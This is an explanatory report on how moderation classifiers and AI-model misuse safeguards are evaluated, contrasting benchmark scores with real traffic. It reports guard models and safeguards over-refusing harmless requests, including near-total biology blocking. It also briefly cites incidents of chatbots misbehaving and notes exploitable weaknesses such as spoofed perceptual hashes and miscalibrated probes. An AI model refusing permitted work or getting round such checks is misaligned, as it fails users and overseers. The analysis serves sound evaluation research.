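# How platforms validate content and misuse classifiers, compared with published benchmarks and frontier AI safeguards

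## What moderation classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A moderation classifier is a model that scores how likely a post, account or message is to break a given rule. Platforms use these models because people upload too much for anyone to read. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the output of Facebook and Instagram that quarter at hundreds of billions of pieces of content. A platform's trust and safety team writes and enforces the rules. The full written version of a rule, including its exceptions, is called a policy. The team also validates the classifiers, which means finding out how often they are wrong and in which direction.

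Companies that build AI models run similar classifiers on users' requests to stop the models from helping with, for example, a biological weapon. Academic researchers also build classifiers and compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of examples labeled with the right answers. All of them report measures such as precision and recall. But the same classifier can score very well or very badly on some of these measures depending on how rare violations are in the material, so benchmark and platform results are seldom directly comparable.

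### One post's way through a platform

Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) is the fullest public account of how platforms moderate content. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, talked to six companies for it, including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble.

Before other users see an uploaded picture, software compares its hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, with databases of hashes from material the platform has already banned. *Common Automation Models*, part of a curriculum from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), explains the two main types. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash such as PhotoDNA is similar for similar pictures, so it also finds resized copies. But it is easier to fool, because an attacker can craft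 a harmless file with the same perceptual hash as a banned one and trick people into posting it.

*Algorithmic content moderation*, by Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, distinguishes this matching from prediction, a distinction that matters for testing. A matching system only repeats past judgements, including wrong ones, and does not assess new material. A reviewer at Meta once wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, and the system then removed many copies of it. The Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions, reports in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) that 215 users appealed and 98% of them won, but that Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

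A photograph that matches nothing usually goes live within seconds, and classifiers score it shortly before or after. At Facebook, hundreds of classifiers score it, one for each group of policies, according to *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, a 2021 paper by company engineers Torabi, Arora and colleagues. Each classifier returns a number between 0 and 1 that is, in principle, the probability that the post violates the policy. The engineers warn against taking this number literally, because the raw scores need correction against fresh labels, and for some classifiers, in parts of the score range, posts with higher scores are less likely to be violations than posts with lower ones.

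Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate system that uses the classifier's score to delete a post, show it to fewer people, or send it to a human reviewer. Each action has a threshold, the score above which the system takes it. The share of enforcement that is automated varies widely by policy. According to Ofcom, fully automated tools made 99% of Pinterest's spam removals and 3% of its self-harm removals in the last quarter of 2022.

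Many platforms also run their tests in sequence, so that one needing little compute handles most of the traffic and a more demanding one handles the rest. Yan (2023), in *Content Moderation & Fraud Detection*, describes how LinkedIn looks for sexual harassment in private messages with three models. The first scores the sender, the second the message, and the third the whole conversation, and each later model runs only if the one before it found something suspicious. The later models can't catch anything the first one didn't flag, however good they are.

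If the photograph goes to human review, it joins a queue and may stay visible while it waits. Meta orders its queue by how likely a violation is, how fast the item is spreading and how severe the harm would be. Users can also add items to the queue by reporting them. Violations that no classifier flagged and no user reported never reach the queue, so even careful review of it gives no information about what the platform misses.

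Reviewers often have little context for what they are judging. Joshua Sklar, a former Facebook moderator, recalls in The Markup's *How automated content moderation works* (2024) that he could see almost nothing beyond the post itself, so he could not have told if someone had spelled out a slur across a series of images. The reviewer may also be a language model. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models have already replaced half of Meta's human review requests.

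If the platform removes the photograph, the uploader can normally appeal and have a person review it, but this doesn't always happen. During the war in Gaza, after Meta had temporarily lowered its removal thresholds for content from the region, its systems took down a video of a strike at Al-Shifa hospital and then rejected the user's appeal. The Oversight Board found that both decisions were based on a classifier score, without human review. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Four months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban was often through more AI. Both could be true if few appeals reach a final decision.

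### Misuse classifiers on AI models

Developers of the strongest AI models use many of the same methods to check a prompt, a reply or a whole exchange instead of a post. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, for restricted help with biology, or when the model starts to produce something harmful. When a classifier detects either, the request goes to a weaker model. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* adds that the checks run on every request and cover the files and search results the model reads as well as the user's words. If someone tries to extract the model's reasoning, no model answers. Anthropic also keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

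AI companies block, reroute or log content where platforms would delete, demote or queue it. They also chain classifiers in stages, as platforms do. In the production system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) evaluates, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that works on the AI model's internal activations, and the second is a heavier ensemble. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, applies two thresholds to the probe's score, and only the uncertain cases between them go to a second classifier.

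Unlike a social media post, a conversation with an AI model has no audience, so no bystander reports it. The nearest thing to an appeal is a feedback button, and Anthropic uses the complaints to narrow its safeguards. The company also deliberately accepts more false positives in order to miss less misuse. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and its classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless as a safety margin. A social network that blocked almost all posts on a subject would soon lose most of the users interested in it.

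### Counting the errors

To measure a classifier's errors, its decisions are compared with those of a labeller, the person or language model that decides whether each sampled item breaks the policy. The labeller's decisions are treated as the right answers. Each labelled item then falls into one of four groups: violating and flagged (a true positive, TP), harmless but flagged (a false positive, FP), violating but not flagged (a false negative, FN), or harmless and not flagged (a true negative, TN). All the usual measures are ratios of these counts.

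Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the policy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags. Prevalence is the share of items that violate the policy or, in many company reports, the share of views that go to violating items. These two measures of prevalence can differ a lot, because one viral post may get more views than a thousand obscure ones.

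Now take 1,000,000 posts, of which 0.1% violate a policy, and a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. That sounds like a good classifier. There are 1,000 violating posts, and it flags 900 of them and misses 100. There are 999,000 harmless posts, and it flags 1% of those, which is 9,990. Altogether it has flagged 10,890 posts, of which 900 deserved it:

precision = 900 / (900 + 9,990) = 8.3%

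F1 = 2 × 0.083 × 0.90 / (0.083 + 0.90) ≈ 0.15

Eleven of every twelve flagged posts are harmless. On a test set of the same size in which half of the posts are violations, the classifier flags 450,000 of the 500,000 violating posts and 5,000 of the 500,000 harmless ones. Precision rises to 98.9% and F1 to about 0.94, although the classifier has not changed.

| Measure | Formula | 0.1% of posts violate | 50% of posts violate |
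|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (of items) | (TP + FN) / all items | 0.1% | 50% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% | 1% |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / all items | 1.09% | 45.5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 8.3% | 98.9% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.15 | 0.94 |

The general relation, with *p* for prevalence among items, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, is

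precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. Raising recall from 90% to 100% in the example would lift precision only to 9.1%. To reach 90% precision at the old recall, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.01%, or one harmless post in 10,000, and a test set with a few thousand harmless examples is too small to establish a rate that low. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading here because a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, while the one in the example is 99.0% accurate.

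A prevalence of 0.1% is realistic. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that adult nudity and sexual activity accounted for 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content for 0.20–0.21%. Torabi and colleagues, who counted posts rather than views, worked with policies that one in 10,000 or even one in 100,000 posts violated. At one in 100,000, the classifier above would have a precision of less than 0.1%.

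The choice of denominator can also make the same mistakes look common or rare. Meta reported that about one in ten of the items it removed in the third quarter of 2025 were removed in error, and that these errors made up less than one in 1,000 of all content produced. Users whose posts are removed will care more about the first figure. Meta's precision of around 90% does not contradict the 8.3% in the example, because it describes removals, which result from thresholds, classifiers and reviewers together, rather than everything a classifier flags.

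AI companies tend to publish something closer to a flag rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports how often each system refused requests in its first week on production traffic, and Anthropic's August 2026 update to its biology safeguards reduced biology-related reroutings by about 85%. If real misuse is very rare, the flag rate is close to the false positive rate (1.09% against 1% in the example), but it can't be used to estimate recall.

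### What outsiders can know

Most absolute figures on how well platforms' classifiers work are confidential. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy separates operational metrics, such as counts of removals and appeals, from evaluation metrics, such as precision and recall, which require a human to judge whether each decision was correct. Davy, a former data scientist on the trust and safety team at the design company Canva, says that companies rely on evaluation metrics internally but mostly publish operational ones.

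Outsiders can learn only a limited amount about classifier errors from counts. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta was probably removing more innocent posts, but nobody could calculate how many, because not everyone appeals and some groups appeal far more readily than others. The appeal reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that the platform overturns, is therefore no substitute for precision. Davy complained that Meta published no precision figure, but Meta included one in its December 2025 report. The headline figures for the first half of 2026 still don't include recall.

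Companies also measure their own performance in transparency reports. Meta's *Precision* (2025) concedes that labellers make mistakes and that the precision figure covers only "the majority" of enforcement actions. Changes in labelling can also make prevalence appear to change. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the reported prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which the company attributes to better reviewer training and new review workflows. Announcements of new technology deserve more suspicion than these reports. Meta says that its new AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, but it doesn't give the original number of mistakes.

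Engineers' papers are the best source on method and on practical constraints, such as the roughly 1,000 new labels a day that Facebook could get for each policy group. They are weaker evidence of results. Torabi and colleagues tested their estimates partly on simulated labels, generated from curves that experts had fitted by hand to past data, because even the company didn't have correct labels for billions of posts. The papers also come from a small set of firms. Yan's survey of industry practice draws on Meta, LinkedIn, Uber, Airbnb, DoorDash, Cloudflare and Stack Exchange, and some of that work concerns food tags and holiday listings.

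Outside scrutiny provides limited evidence of how well safeguards work. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest platforms, but Davy found that the audit reports and the platforms' own risk reports rarely include figures that would show whether a safeguard works. The Oversight Board can obtain internal facts that no company would volunteer, as in the Colombian case, but it picks emblematic cases, which can't be used to calculate an error rate. Leaks sometimes contain figures that companies withhold. Internal Meta documents included an estimate that 10% of the company's advertising revenue came from scammers. Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view, and outsiders can't settle the matter without the rest of the files.

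The remaining evidence comes from interviews and talks. Sklar's account is first-hand and specific, but it is one person's memory of one team. Ofcom had wider access, but on terms that limit what readers can check. Companies took part voluntarily, Ofcom used their non-public information without attribution, and the process it describes is a simplified composite that may not match any single service. Its description is a good guide to how moderation generally works, but it doesn't show how well any one company does it.

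## How published benchmarks are built, and how scores change on real traffic

Platforms are secretive about their own figures, but anyone can download a benchmark and run a classifier on it. Its builders must decide where to look for items, how many violations to include, what counts as a violation, and which single label to store for each item. These decisions can affect the score more than the choice of classifier does, and most of them raise it above what the same classifier would get on random traffic.

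### What goes into a benchmark

Hate speech is so rare on ordinary platforms that researchers would have to label thousands of harmless random posts to find a handful of violations, so they usually search for telltale words instead. *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro et al., 2024) collected Nigerian tweets both ways. One sample was drawn using a list of 89 hate-related words and 45 names of groups that are often attacked, and a third of its tweets were hateful. In a random sample of 30,000 tweets, 0.16% were. Only 7.5% of the hateful tweets in the first sample contained none of the listed words, compared with 93.8% in the random sample. A classifier that had learned little more than the word list would therefore score very well on the first sample but miss nearly all the hateful tweets in the random one.

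Guard models are classifiers that screen what users ask a language model or what it replies. The prompt sets used to test them also contain a far higher share of violations than a platform's traffic does. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) counts 362 harmful prompts among 2,853 in the test set of ToxicChat, a collection of real questions to a public chatbot demo, and 233 among 359 in a test set from Nvidia's Aegis. These shares depend on what counts as harmful. The first count includes attempts to jailbreak the chatbot, and the second includes prompts marked "needs caution". *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) puts the unsafe share of ToxicChat below 7%. Even 7% is about 70 times the 0.1% prevalence among items in the earlier worked example, and higher prevalence raises precision and F1.

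Every benchmark also has its own definition of harm. Annotators for WildGuardTest, a widely used prompt set, answered whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the model refused. Many systems give only one verdict, so someone has to merge the three answers before grading those systems, and it isn't obvious how to grade a reply that opens with a refusal and then helps. In the audit that *CourtGuard* (2026) describes, many disagreements between a system's verdict and the benchmark's label came from this merging or from different definitions of harm, rather than from labelling mistakes. Some guard model developers skip benchmarks whose definition of harm doesn't fit theirs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open guard model, leaves out a multilingual toxicity set because a user who swears at a chatbot isn't asking it for anything harmful.

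Finally, a benchmark stores one answer per item, even when annotators disagreed. Aegis had 12 annotators, and *RSafe* (2025) gives their agreement as 74%. Some researchers drop disputed items, as *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) did for its overall scores on two of its four test sets, keeping only texts with unanimous labels. This makes the labels cleaner but the test easier, since a real moderation queue includes disputed posts. The stored answers also stay the same when a platform rewrites its policy.

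### Functional tests

A single score on held-out data, the part of a dataset not used in training, shows little about what a classifier gets wrong. The score may also be too high, because the held-out data has the same gaps as the training data. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) addresses these problems with an approach borrowed from software testing. It lists 29 things a hate speech classifier should be able to do, based on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups, and tests each one with purpose-written cases that annotators checked.

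Each functional test is a group of cases that share one feature and one right answer. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the simple example of a classifier that should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza". Harder contrasts include text that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages, with 27 tests in most of them. It omits reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in many of the languages.

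XSTest does something similar for language models and their guards. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), it contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.8% for its guard on XSTest, or 12 of the 250 safe prompts.

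A functional test contains as many cases of each kind as its creators wrote, regardless of how often people post them. The cases are also unambiguous by design. So a high score can't predict performance on a platform, although a low score on one group of cases is a good reason not to deploy the classifier there.

### A day of tweets

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough comparison of the two kinds of benchmark with real traffic. It took all of the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, removed retweets, and drew 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, 240,000 in all. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. Hateful tweets made up 0.7% of the total on average, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya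 to 1.7% in India.

The researchers then ran publicly available classifiers on these tweets, on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck. They measured average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold. To calculate it, they ranked the tweets by score, found what share of the tweets down to each hateful one were hateful, and averaged those shares. A ranking that puts every hateful tweet first scores 100%. Across models, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

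Some of this drop occurs because hateful tweets are rare. A classifier that ranked tweets at random would get an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence of hateful tweets, which is about 0.7% on HateDay and much higher on a set where hate is common. So 9.4% is more than ten times better than chance. It's still too low for automatic removal, because the best classifier didn't reach 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold in any of the twelve samples.

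The classifiers struggled to tell hateful tweets from tweets that were only offensive, such as ordinary insults. The ratio of offensive to hateful tweets ranged from 2.5:1 in French to 19:1 in Portuguese. On average, 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Other false positives quoted hate speech, were a few letters away from being hateful, or were replies that made no sense without the tweet they answered.

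The classifiers missed political hate disproportionately often in ten of the twelve samples, and gender-based hate in seven. Academic datasets contain relatively little political hate. Classifiers performed better where the targets studied in a language or country more closely matched the targets of real hate there. This correlation was strong (0.76), but it is limited evidence because it rests on only twelve points. The amount of labelled data had no significant effect. Annotators were also more likely to have disagreed about the missed tweets, which suggests that dropping disputed items from a benchmark raises scores.

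Part of the gap probably comes from differences in how hate is defined. HateDay counts attacks on political groups as hate, giving "Greens are vermin" as an example, and such attacks make up as much as 66% of the hate in the German sample. A classifier built for a narrower definition would score lower on these tweets even if it worked as intended.

Human review would help, but reviewers who checked only the 1% of tweets with the highest scores would find just 20–40% of the hate in most samples. To find more than 80%, they would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, which is 5.1 million a day for English.

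NaijaHate had already found the same pattern in Nigeria. Its best classifiers had an average precision of 83–90% on the usual kinds of test set and 34% on random tweets. A model trained on HateXplain, an American dataset, scored 84.2% on held-out HateXplain posts and 0.6% on the random Nigerian tweets.

These results are now dated, because HateDay's classifiers are from August 2024 or earlier and its two general-purpose language models were small, with 8 billion parameters each. Tonneau and colleagues also had no access to platforms' private models, or to the user histories and conversations that platforms can use. The 20,000 tweets for Kenya included only 31 hateful ones, so some individual figures are very uncertain. But the more recent test below finds a similar gap with much better models.

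### Bluesky posts and current models

Bluesky publishes both its posts and its moderation labels, so outsiders can compare a live system with other classifiers on the same posts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses these data to build ModerationBench, which has four sets of 1,000 posts from 2025. The first is a random sample. The second contains posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine categories such as porn, threats and rudeness. For the third, the researchers searched for unlabelled posts that closely resembled those in the second. The fourth comes from verified organisations such as newspapers and universities, where violations should be very rare.

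Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged as violations 2.7% of the random posts, 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had labelled, 34.6% of the lookalikes and none of the organisations' posts. A violation here is any post that meets a label's definition. Bluesky wouldn't necessarily remove such a post, since it allows consensual adult content that is labelled.

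The table shows the results for language models that had the full policy in their prompt, for two guard models, and for Bluesky's own system.

| System | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, already moderated posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
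| Llama Guard 4, its own rules | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.91 |

The last column is nearly worthless as a test because the set consists of posts that Bluesky's system had already flagged. A program that flagged every post in the set would have a precision of about 0.84, a recall of 1 and therefore an F1 of 0.91, which is exactly what Bluesky's system scores. The four general models score 0.92. On random posts, the same four range from 0.41 to 0.60. A benchmark built from a platform's past removals would not have shown that difference.

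Meta made Llama Guard by further training Llama 4 to recognise Meta's own list of harms. On random posts, Llama Guard scores 0.14, against 0.44 for Llama 4, and it flags 15% of the organisations' posts, none of which is a violation. Adding Bluesky's policy to the prompt helps, but Llama Guard still does worse than Llama 4. Meta intended it for prompts and replies rather than social media posts, so these results don't measure how well it does its usual job. They do show that a guard model trained on one set of rules may not follow a different set given in the prompt.

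Bluesky's system produced no false positives on the random posts but missed seven of every eight violations. Acting only on very high scores produces this pattern. Part of Bluesky's system applies fixed thresholds to scores from an outside vendor, Hive, and adds the self-harm label only when the score is 0.96 or higher.

The random set is small for comparing recall. A rate of 2.7% in 1,000 posts means 27 violating posts, but the published recall figures fit a total of 24 better. In that case, Gemini 3.5 found 16, GPT-5.6 found 14 and Bluesky's system found 3. The 95% confidence interval for recall is about 47% to 82% for Gemini and 4% to 31% for Bluesky. Gemini's recall is therefore higher than Bluesky's, but the sample is too small to show which of the better models has the highest recall. They do differ in false positives, with about 13 for Gemini and 31 for GPT-5.6.

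The labels treated as correct here are also the researchers', not Bluesky's. None of them came from professional moderators, and the labellers saw each post without the conversation around it. They disagreed with Bluesky about one in six of the posts it had labelled. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow for categories like rudeness, so Majumdar and colleagues pieced together the detailed policy for the models' prompts from public sources. If Bluesky's staff work from stricter or looser rules, some of its apparent misses were deliberate decisions.

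### Scores for guard models

HaloGuard 1.0, released in July 2026, scores well on the usual benchmarks. Across seven prompt sets, its smaller version has an average F1 of 90.9%, with a precision of 91.8%, a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5%. At the 0.1% prevalence of the earlier example, the same error rates would produce about 43,000 false alarms and 905 correct flags per million prompts, a precision of about 2%.

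That isn't a reliable forecast, because the false positive rate also depends on the material. ModerationBench's published figures imply that Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the harmless posts in the random set but about 11% of the harmless ones among the lookalikes. Prompt benchmarks are often full of lookalikes too, so a guard might do better on everyday requests, but it might also do worse. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports false positive rates for the same model of 22.1% on a different English test set and 68.5% on prompts in Indian languages.

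Other papers accept error rates that would overwhelm a large service with false alarms. *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guard models, calls a 9.1% false positive rate on prompts low. When a reported rate really is low, the test set is often too small to confirm it. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports an F1 of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.42%, but that rate comes from one false alarm on 238 harmless prompts and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.3%. If 0.1% of prompts were harmful, precision would be 90% at the low end of that range and 4% at the high end.

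Some benchmark labels also appear to be wrong. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors and concluded that the label was wrong in 51.5% of them. Most of these were prompts labelled harmful that they considered safe, such as a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". *GLiGuard* (2026) reports mistakes in the opposite direction, with prompts about covert poisoning and planned theft labelled as safe. Both reviews are probably right about many of their examples, but each was done by the guard's own developers, who checked only items where their model disagreed with the label. Such a review can raise a model's score but not lower it, because it skips the items where the model agrees with a faulty label. Even with the corrections, HaloGuard's precision in the example would rise only to about 3%.

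Training data can also overlap with the test. HaloGuard is trained partly on material from WildGuard, Aegis and ToxicChat, and is tested on all three. The Aegis and ToxicChat material comes only from their training portions, which is common practice, but training still exposes the model to the benchmarks' phrasing and labelling conventions. HaloGuard's larger version has its biggest leads over rival guards on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, as one would expect if this exposure helped.

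*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a widely used detector of attacks on language models scored a perfect F1 on a test set that overlaps with public data, but zero on 200 examples it hadn't seen. The paper attributes the gap to memorisation, though the second set may also require a skill the detector wasn't trained in. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2% fall in performance on newly written prompts and suggests the same cause may be responsible.

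A guard's makers may not know about the overlap. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that some public base models, the raw models that others build on, can reproduce complete test questions and answers that don't appear in their input. It examined 20 general benchmarks, so the evidence about guard models is indirect. But most guards start from a public base model, so they inherit any test items that leaked into its training data.

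### Audits of commercial services

Many smaller platforms buy moderation instead of building it. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that offers the Perspective toxicity classifier. They sent over five million queries using four hate speech datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts.

The same service could look lenient on one dataset and overly strict on another. On ToxiGen, a largely machine-written set of subtle hate, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts and missed 75.4% of the hate. On HateXplain, which consists of short and explicit posts, it wrongly flagged 42.3% of the harmless texts and missed 20.6% of the hate. A customer who had seen only one of these results would choose the wrong threshold for the other kind of material. The services also reacted to the mere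 mention of some groups. Of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385.

Other auditors have used records of real conversations. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, collected 68 published incidents in which a chatbot misbehaved, wrote a corrected version of each, and tested ten moderation systems on both. OpenAI's moderation service caught 8 of the 68 incidents and Perspective caught 7, with no false alarms. LLM Guard, an open-source tool, caught 52 but also flagged 35 of the 68 corrected conversations, a false positive rate of 51%. (The paper's table says 40%, because it divides by the number of flags instead of the number of safe conversations.)

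The 88% miss rate is an unfair measure of how well OpenAI's service detects harmful content, because more than a third of the incidents involved false information, which toxicity filters don't try to detect. GPT-4o caught 61 incidents with 5 false alarms, using a prompt that listed the researchers' own categories of harm. Much of its lead may come from having the right definitions.

Definitions matter just as much in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested three systems on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions. Recall was 0.09 for OpenAI's service, 0.03 for Google's ShieldGemma and 0.34 for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard had the highest recall, but about 90% of its flags came from a category for specialised advice, which is what therapists are there to give. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on harmful and harmless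 material, was 0.51, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

### What benchmarks are good for

A benchmark is still the easiest way to compare two classifiers, because it tests both on the same items and labels. Llama Guard's poor performance relative to Llama 4 is informative even though the exact share of violations on Bluesky is uncertain. But a ranking holds only for similar material. On already moderated posts, Shieldstral, a guard model from the French company Mistral, and the general model it came from both score 0.91. On random posts, Shieldstral scores 0.13 and the general model 0.35. Perspective had done worse than academic classifiers in earlier tests on academic data, yet on HateDay's random tweets it did better than the open-source classifiers in every language except German. Tonneau and colleagues think this is because Perspective's developers tuned it for real-world use.

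Benchmarks also catch regressions, cases where a new version gets worse at something the old one could do. The share of violations in the test set hardly matters for this purpose, as long as the set stays the same, but the choice of measure does. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tests what happens to a probe of the kind described earlier when a developer updates the underlying AI model but leaves the probe and its threshold unchanged. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1% to 15%. AUROC, a common ranking measure that gives the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, changed by less than 0.006 in all the main tests. The items stayed in nearly the same order while many harmless ones moved above the threshold, so a team that tracked only AUROC would have missed the problem.

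Functional tests are well suited to checking for known weaknesses, such as misjudging quoted slurs or harmless uses of "kill", and a team can add a case whenever it discovers a new one. But public tests become less informative once developers can train on them. XSTest has only 450 prompts, yet HaloGuard's training data includes nearly 21,000 records listed under XSTest's name, so a good XSTest result would reveal little about HaloGuard. Platforms can avoid this problem by keeping their own test items private, and they can label those items according to the policy they enforce.

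## Setting the right answers: policies, expert labels and reference sets

Before a platform can test a classifier on its own posts, someone has to decide which of those posts break the rules. Platforms base these decisions on their written policies, because the same post may be welcome on one service and banned on another. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) explain in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, that when a platform calls a removal "wrong" or reports its "precision", it is judging against its own policy at the time, not against any outside truth.

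A platform's policy is usually several documents. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people then at Spotify, describes platform-wide principles, narrower policies for each product, and detailed guidelines for the people who label. The guidelines matter most for testing, because frontline reviewers are largely not allowed to use discretion, according to *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a small moderation model from the company Zentropi. Policy teams try to write rules that any two people would apply in the same way, and they add exceptions as new cases come up. For example, a rule against calls for violence that defines violence and lists the protected groups leaves reviewers much less to decide than a rule against "offensive content about protected groups", where they must judge what is offensive.

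Chakrabarti and colleagues also have a method for finding unclear wording. A language model rewords the policy without changing its meaning, and an automated tool labels the same posts under both versions. People then read only the posts that got different labels, and revise the policy. They repeat this until the two sets of labels match with an F1 above 0.9. The method can't find a passage that the tool misreads in the same way in both versions.

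### Who makes the labels

Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, describe in unusual detail how one platform turns a policy into test labels. They rank labellers by how much their decisions can be trusted. Policy experts, who write the rules and make the final decision on what they mean, are at the top. Below them are subject matter experts, specialists whose training lets them produce the most reliable labels, and then lead reviewers, who oversee the main workforce. At the bottom are labellers cheap enough to use at scale, including large teams of non-expert reviewers, language models and older kinds of classifier.

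Pinterest can't afford to have experts label everything, so it has them build a fairly small reference set, the Golden Set, and scores all other labellers against it.

A language model needs this kind of check each time its instructions change. Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify 2,115 playlist requests, which a music platform's moderators had helped label, using several versions of the same policy text. Accuracy was highest with a version that had bullet points and sections, and lowest with a wordy one. A version with altered punctuation and a shortened one produced almost equal accuracy, at 78.9% and 79.0%, but the model's answers differed for some requests. Changing the prompt can therefore change the outcome for a user even when accuracy barely changes, so it makes sense to test each prompt as if it were a new labeller.

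### Building and scoring the Golden Set

Pinterest ties every label to a fixed version of the policy. Candidates for the Golden Set come from user reports and samples drawn to estimate prevalence, among other sources. Software selects some of these candidates, subject matter experts label them, and the result becomes a new numbered version of the set. The system then scores labellers on how well they agree with one another and with the experts.

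For agreement, Pinterest uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two labellers would produce by chance:

κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *a* is the share of items on which the two agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree if each kept its number of "violating" labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

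Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 posts and each marks 10 as violating, 5 of them marked by both. They agree on those 5 and on the 985 that neither marked, so *a* is 0.99. By chance they would agree on 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802 of the posts. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49. If each had marked half the posts as violating, the same 99% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.98.

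Plain agreement rates can therefore look high when violations are rare. In the Bluesky test described earlier, Majumdar and colleagues' two labellers disagreed about only 31 of the 1,000 random posts, but only 27 posts ended up labelled as violations. Even if both labellers had marked all 27 from the start, kappa would have been only about 0.62. They disagreed far more often about posts that Bluesky had already labelled (163 of 1,000), mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats.

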